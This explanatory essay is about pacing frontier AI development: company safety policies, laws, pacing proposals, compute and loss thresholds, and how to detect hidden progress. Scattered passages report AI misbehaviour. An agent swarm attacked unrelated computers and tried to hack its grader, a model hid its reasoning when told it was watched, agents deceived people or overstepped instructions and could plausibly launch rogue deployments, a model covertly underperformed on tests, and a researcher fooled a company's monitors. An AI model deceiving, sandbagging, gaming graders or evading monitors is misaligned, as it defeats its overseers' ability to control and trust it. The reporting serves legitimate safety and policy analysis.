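Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, released on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026). According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026), the company now has discretion over whether to continue. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). TIME also reported a narrower promise to delay development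 if Anthropic's leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition may seldom hold in a close race.

Other parts of the policy became stronger. Anthropic now publishes risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It includes rules for outside review of the risk reports and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

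One of the policy's thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Shortly before its shares began trading in November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet it, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). A few days later, the research group METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company then activated part of the policy.

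Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to reach their finding, but the company removed the most important evidence from the public version, calling it proprietary. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the companies still decide how much access outside evaluators get.

OpenAI's December 2023 framework barred the company from releasing a model that still scored "high" on a danger scale after safeguards, and from further developing one that scored "critical". The April 2025 version requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". An internal group advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions.

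The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). The clause requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Rodriguez gives a 2026 example of OpenAI using its discretion. OpenAI found that its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking, and paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. Testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under the rule for drugs,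 a reviewer would have refused approval, because the developer must supply convincing evidence of safety.

Google DeepMind published the first version of its safety framework in May 2024 and the third in September 2025. The framework defines "critical capability levels", and the company runs early-warning tests to see whether a model is approaching one. Before releasing a model that has reached such a level, the company reviews a written argument that the risks are acceptable. The 2025 version extended this review to some large-scale internal uses and added to the framework the risk that a model might resist human control. The company also wrote in 2025 that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

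All three companies have therefore made at least some of their restraint depend on what their rivals do. Such conditions can support cooperation, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model the prospect of a response keeps firms from cheating. But a single careless developer can then give the others a reason to lower their standards.

### What the law adds

Laws in the European Union, California and New York make some of these promises legally binding. The table shows separately what developers must report and what officials can forbid.

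| Law | Developers covered | Main duties to report | Power to forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Since August 2026, the Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report on new models, report serious incidents within 15 days | None before training or release. Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
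| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | None before training or release. Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

New York's legislature originally voted to bar developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version it agreed on with the governor dropped this ban and followed California's approach.

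California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives the promises in it legal force, but the company chooses what to promise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the California law, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He worries that companies will give regulators one document and use another to make their real decisions.

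The European Commission has the strongest power of the three, but only over models offered in Europe. It can keep a dangerous model off the European market but cannot stop the developer from training a successor in the United States. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before moving to the next step, the way a drug company must before its first human trial.

### From the July letter to the November plan

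In late July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, whose text appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the frontier. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and the number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

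In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, including by trying to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet.

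He proposed three steps. Every leading company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI later did the same. However, Mowshowitz writes that neither has given evaluators everything "employee-like access" implies, because both have trade secrets to protect.

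The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the call within 48 hours. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Sam Altman of OpenAI says that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at his company. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that President Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax" a day later.

On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode shows that a company's own review can block a finished product, but the delay seems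 to have been only weeks.

The next day Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Hindustan Times noted that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

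- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently
- a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It set no penalty and no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it would not slow the race. Business Standard adds that the accord named no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose a reviewer and standard that suit it. The accord could still help a later approval system, which would need the same monitoring and audits.

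Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, with an outline for a federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarise its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
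- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- A much more capable model could not help to improve its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- Developers could not pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

This plan would give a reviewer the power to refuse approval, which neither the accord nor the American state laws do. It also addresses the worry that approval before sale comes too late for AI, because the reviewer could act before training or internal use. Amodei proposed no values for the thresholds and left them to a qualified agency, so nobody can yet say how strict the plan would be.

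Congress would have difficulty passing the plan over the president's opposition. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats from January. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House of Representatives, which he considers much harder. Some lawmakers think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright.

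### How much time the delays gain

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him saying that no incident caused the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

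Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. The delay was probably real, because the company had already mentioned postponing pretraining "for more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to continue.

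Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or between one and two hours for each day that training is postponed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

Six weeks is the delay to the start of one training run, while two to three days is the estimated delay to when AI becomes dangerous, which also depends on the rest of AI research. The only reason Lifland gives for the small effect is that Anthropic did not stop its research and development. Its staff and existing models can keep improving algorithms and data, and the computers reserved for the run may be free for experiments. The run can use whatever they have learned by the time it starts. Other companies' training runs also continue.

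Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about how much the delay would hurt Anthropic even if Lifland is right about how much it would help everyone else. A company that delays alone can lose much of its lead while barely changing when the danger arrives, which is the main reason to want a common rule.

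Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period during which it does not use a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. If the company kept to this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

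A waiting period matters more as AI gets better at research. To see why, suppose that building the next model would take 120 days without help from the company's newest model, which speeds up the work as soon as the company is allowed to use it. The table gives the number of days until the next model is ready.

| Effect of the newest model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
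| Doubles the speed of research | 60 | 67 | 90 | 105 |
| Makes research ten times as fast | 12 | 25 | 66 | 93 |

If a company must wait 60 days before using a model that doubles its research speed, it does 60 days' work at the old pace during the wait. With the model, it would have done 120 days' work in that time, so it needs another 30 days to do the rest. The wait therefore delays it by 30 days. If the model makes research ten times as fast, the same wait delays the company by 54 days. The rule's effect thus grows with AI's contribution to research, from little when AI contributes little to a strong slowdown when AI could cause a sudden acceleration. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

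The effect of a waiting period depends heavily on what triggers it. Amodei's wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by releasing many small improvements to its researchers. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait applies to every improvement and that the rule begins in January 2027, which he calls generous.

Limits on computing power might gain more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of computing power would delay an explosion in AI capability by a year. Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into capability research and other work, and publish the totals for an auditor to check. Larsen and Dean admit that the line between capability research and safety research is hard to draw.

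All of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project, which campaigns for a slowdown, and nobody can yet check them against what happened. The ranking of the three measures is more credible than the numbers, because postponing one run leaves most research untouched, a repeated wait slows each generation of models, and a limit on computing power slows research continuously.

### A cap on assessed risk

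Thresholds, waiting periods and limits on computing power are all proxies for risk. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the government eventually limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company's activities created, and the government would set a maximum. The paper's example of such a rule is that companies "must incur less than 1% existential risk per month".

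A company could comply with this cap by developing more slowly, improving its security, or switching to a less efficient but safer kind of algorithm. If it had strong evidence that its next model was safe, it could build that model without delay. A fixed limit on computing power gives a company no such reward for reducing the danger.

The example also shows that a limit can sound modest and still allow a lot of risk. One company exactly at the limit would have an 11 percent risk each year, as in Gan's simplest case, and three such companies with independent risks would have a combined risk of about 30 percent a year. A government would therefore need to cap the total risk and divide it among the companies.

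The greater difficulty is measurement. Lifland and colleagues call the cap their best guess at the ideal system, but expect it to need more preparation than other rules. They also warn that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse the subjective assessments it requires. They would start with rules easier to check. For example, companies might have to devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to serving customers, or do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

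By November the same group was warning against relying on case-by-case approval for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers a system in which a company must stop if it cannot convince auditors that its model is safe. He argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable of serious harm, so auditors under commercial pressure might certify dangerous models as safe. He also fears that such a system would act too late, and he shares Carpenter and Ezell's worry about theft before release.

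Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. His plan addresses part of Westover's criticism, since regulators could block training as well as release, but someone must still judge whether safety has kept up. While those judgements remain poor, a waiting period has the advantage of applying whatever the assessor concludes.

### Incumbents, China and delayed benefits

Critics accuse the companies of asking for rules that would protect them from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, argued that firms with large legal teams would write the rules and keep new competitors out, Freedom Bunker reports.

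Amodei replies that the law would apply only to frontier companies, so smaller ones would not bear its costs. This protects most start-ups, but one that caught up with the leaders would face the same reviews with less money and experience. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest testing every proposal for whether it would concentrate power in a few companies or put cautious ones at a disadvantage. The accord deserves at least as much suspicion by that test as Amodei's plan, since it leaves the companies to set the standards together.

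Trump's main objection is that slowing down would help China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September, as quoted in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. The strength of this objection depends on how long the delay lasts and how much Chinese developers rely on American progress.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six or seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have proved, and sometimes benefit from theft. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of models to learn from. This argument is persuasive for a short delay, although Chinese companies might respond by doing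 more research of their own.

The American lead is less useful for a long delay. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead, and would therefore need an international agreement. Amodei would instead try to lengthen the lead, and supports three bills to tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

The New Indian Express applies the model by Roussel and colleagues to this strategy and places it in the region called Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In that model, the laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. Export controls don't increase that fear, but sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with China might.

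Slowing AI development also delays any benefits it would bring. Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, supports laws to keep humans in control of AI development. But the author fears that alarm over AI self-improvement will lead to bans on useful progress in fields such as medicine. Fist and Khan also warn that a slowdown could postpone new cures and other large benefits, and they are unsure it would be worthwhile.

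Rodriguez replies that people could keep using today's models, which nobody has fully exploited, while companies stopped building stronger ones. Limiting research could also make existing models more widely available. In an illustration by Larsen and Dean, shifting computing power out of capability research raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. Wider access would not replace a cure that only a more capable model could find. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, accepts such delays because he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

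### The American and Chinese talks

In its first public response to the call for pacing, the Chinese government dismissed the campaign as "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

The two governments nevertheless began to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported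 that no written statement from the talks contained this promise.

If both countries use it honestly, an incident channel could help each learn sooner about dangers the other has discovered. Neither government has announced a limit on capability, computing power or speed, so neither has given the other a reason to slow down.

In his September essay, Amodei sets out four increasingly ambitious levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, modelled on Cold War missile limits. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

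## Finding hidden progress in AI development

An AI company can make a large advance without anyone outside noticing. Nuclear tests are harder to hide because they shake the ground, and drug trials because they need volunteers. An AI company may use its best model internally for months before releasing it to customers. Many improvements are also new algorithms, which need no new buildings or extra chips.

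On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published charts of the company's models going back to 2023. The charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

### Models that stay inside the company

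An unreleased model matters to rivals and regulators because its developer can use it to build the next one. METR's November report on Anthropic described three such models that had finished training between July and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* recounts that staff who used the most capable one estimated it made them about 12 times as productive. People judge their own productivity badly, so test scores are better evidence. Anthropic combines many tests into one index, the AECI, and its models' scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

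Outsiders could easily have missed this acceleration. In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger points out that the released models alone still fitted another story, in which progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Counting chips would not have helped either. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power that goes into training) had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

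A late release does not always mean secrecy. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, as Tech Trenches notes, but METR published a measurement of an early version on 8 May.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, which also appeared in May, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings. When success was easy to check, AI agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. When a task was hard, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish it or appear to have finished it.

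METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. If a company can lose track of some of its own agents, an inspector who relies on the company's records may miss them too.

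### How much progress fits into a delay

The time horizon gives a rough way to convert a detection lag into capability. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. The result measures the difficulty of tasks the model can do, not how long it can work unattended.

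*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time of model horizons at about 3.6 months. A lag of *L* months therefore hides growth by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/3.6. Horizons grow by about 30 percent in six weeks, a little more than threefold in six months, and tenfold in a year. The best public models had a horizon of about 27 hours in November 2026, so a developer six months ahead on the same trend would have a model with a horizon of about 86 hours.

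A six-month lag could also hide a change of leader. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones. If a Chinese developer doubled its pace unnoticed, as Anthropic did over a year, and the Americans didn't speed up, it would almost catch up in six months. Outsiders would still think it was half a year behind.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the benchmark exaggerates what AI can do in practice. He compares it with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that real research is messier and that AI can handle only much shorter pieces of it. The time horizon does seem to be shorter for real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents completed 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, which suggests a horizon of about three hours or slightly less.

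The growth rate determines how much progress a lag hides, and it is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could do at about the March success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at 80 percent success, which may be the better standard for work that nobody checks.

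AI systems are also weak at judgement. METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A threefold gain in time horizon therefore does not mean that AI has become three times better at choosing a research direction.

### Ways to find it

The table compares five ways of finding hidden progress.

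| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of training compute | Very large training runs | Efficient models, better algorithms, false reports | Before training, if the law requires it |
| Monitoring of chips and data centres | Where the chips are and, with access to records, what they do | From outside, the purpose of the work | During construction for new sites, within days for records |
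| Evaluators inside companies | Unreleased models, test results, how staff use them | Whatever the company withholds, and other companies | Weeks |
| Protected whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Anything that staff don't know or dare not report | Days to years |
| National intelligence | Foreign projects that admit no inspectors | Small teams and changes in software | Often years |

Whistleblowers and spies can reach places closed to inspectors, but nobody can rely on their timing. A journalist's call revealed the insulin group's breach at UCSF about six months after the fact, and Vladimir Pasechnik exposed the Soviet weapons programme more than 14 years after the ban took effect. In AI, even a six-month delay would hide roughly a threefold gain.

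Employees can also report what an evaluator does not know to ask about. California's SB 53 protects some AI company staff who report catastrophic dangers. But the law does not compensate them if the report damages the company and their shares lose value, and it does not protect employees in other countries.

Intelligence agencies make mistakes in both directions. They underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme tenfold and overestimated Soviet missiles. An overestimate could be as harmful as a missed violation if it persuaded a government that an honest rival was cheating.

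### Why a compute threshold can miss the frontier

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations to train than California's threshold of 10²⁶. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. The threshold was meant to pick out the most dangerous models, but a company with better algorithms can build such a model while staying below the threshold.

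Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, drew the same lesson. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, he said regulators should also look at what models can do and how much AI speeds up research. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOPs. He expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

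Lowering the threshold would help for a while. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of those improvements.

It would also make each run harder to see from outside. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes 100,000 chips about 29 days, while a run of 10²⁵ takes them less than three. A large data centre could complete the shorter run and serve customers for the rest of the month. Inspectors would need the data centre's job records to detect the shorter run.

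backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on tracking computing power. Some of these proposals assume that inspectors would watch every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic said "most" models, so the strongest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10²⁶. If so, the threshold still catches the very top of the range but misses models close behind, some of which were at the frontier when they came out.

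Researchers also need computing power for many experiments before the final training run, and McCandlish still considers computing power an essential resource. A limit on all capability research, like the one Larsen and Dean propose, would therefore be harder to evade through efficient training than a limit on a single run.

### Measuring the model instead of the chips

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a raw model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss falls when a company finds better algorithms, even if it uses no more chips, and the company can measure it long before release. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's plan as a series of common limits on loss. Each company would promise not to go below a limit until its ability to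 understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. This would be staged approval with loss as the threshold, though each company would make its own promise.

Loss does not measure progress from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems by trial and reward. The table shows figures for four OpenAI models from Kaplan's post, as reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

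| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a more capable model. It could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers dangerous because badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers want.

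Comparing companies is also difficult, because a loss figure depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into pieces. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text and dividing it the same way. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the raw version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing other companies' models would require a shared test and a common unit.

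Radar Digital also cites a METR estimate that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as in 2022–25. Capability tests showed no comparable acceleration, and researchers disagree about why. Until they can explain the difference, a sudden fall in loss is a good reason to inspect a company but a poor basis for penalizing it automatically.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up research. He also wants outside evaluators working inside companies and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

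### What evaluators can learn from inside

METR's two investigations of research at Anthropic show how much access matters. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

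In August, Anthropic still believed that its models had not crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly two years of progress in one. It invited METR to check. With access to internal scores, training data and staff, METR estimated that the pace had roughly reached that level by October. Anthropic may have been right in August, since the pace was rising. But METR could detect within weeks what outsiders might not have established until the models were released.

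The public learned less than the evaluators did, and learned it later. One of the models finished training in July, four months before METR described it, and time horizons roughly double in that time. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the right to disclose whether a finding depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed, so readers at least know which findings they have to take on METR's word.

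Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a more permanent arrangement, in which evaluators from several organisations would see the same information as the company's own risk teams. They would check three figures that Anthropic now publishes: how much research AI does, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track and report signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Such a law would matter most for companies that would never invite an evaluator.

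### Whether the measurements can be trusted

Evaluators with good access can still reach the wrong answer. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

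Reassurance based on limited capability does not last long. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by almost 80 percent in three months, about the time between Anthropic's claim and METR's review.

Models can distort their own test results. An agent that cheats on a test looks more capable than it is, so METR's staff check suspicious runs by hand, and a full evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. Covert underperformance is more dangerous when approval depends on a capability threshold, because a model could seem to be below a threshold it had already passed. In November OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some tasks.

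### Checking an agreement between states

Governments that agree to slow down must each be able to obtain evidence about the other. In Gan's main example of a paused race, a 3 percent chance of detection each month is enough to deter cheating if the other country has a year to respond. The next table shows what that detection rate would mean if a country cheated anyway and the time horizons of its AI systems kept doubling every 3.6 months.

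| Chance of detection each month | Time until half of violations come to light | Growth in time horizon by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 months | About 80-fold |
| 10% | 6.6 months | 3.5-fold |
| 30% | 1.9 months | 1.5-fold |
| 50% | 1 month | 1.2-fold |

The first row extrapolates the trend far, but even a much smaller gain could mean that detection comes too late. If each inspection has the same independent chance of finding hidden progress, raising the monthly chance of detection from 3 to 30 percent takes about 12 times as many inspections.

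How long hidden progress can go undetected before an agreement fails depends on the danger as well as the speed of progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that would not want to let development outpace safety, even in secret, can tolerate any delay in detection. States that disagree about the danger have to rely more on inspection.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide. This argument is still useful for finding large sites, but it is weaker now that some frontier models need less computing power, and finding a site doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. An agreement would therefore need a register of chips and some way to check what they are used for, and intelligence agencies would look for chips missing from the register.

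### Protecting secrets during inspection

The evidence that proves compliance is often the evidence rivals most want to see. Anthropic said it removed information from METR's report because it could speed up other developers. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its loss figures gave competitors a clearer view of its position. Rivals that learn they are almost level may also cut safety to get ahead, as some of the race models predict.

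Inspection can also expose security weaknesses. During METR's earlier project, one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic and acted as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes, they would have detected the plan almost immediately. Anthropic needed to know both facts, but an attacker could use the details. Giving outsiders an employee's access also creates more people a foreign government could recruit and more accounts it could steal.

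A regulator sworn to secrecy could receive the full evidence, while the public received only the conclusion and a list of what was left out. Evaluators could also report a weakness privately and publish it after the company had fixed it. Neither method works well between hostile states, because the inspectors may be the people the secrets must be kept from.

States could instead limit inspections to one narrow question, as they did in 1988, when a cable beside the bomb measured its yield without revealing its design. For AI, a data centre could record every job on its chips and give inspectors only a digital fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the records but no longer matches if anyone changes them. Inspectors could later choose a few days at random, examine those records in a secure room at the site, and rerun part of the work to see whether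 the results agreed.

The method would make it risky to alter past records and would keep most of the company's algorithms private. It would not stop an operator from writing false records in the first place, so inspectors would have to rerun some of the jobs. It also could not reveal work done on chips that the country had never declared.
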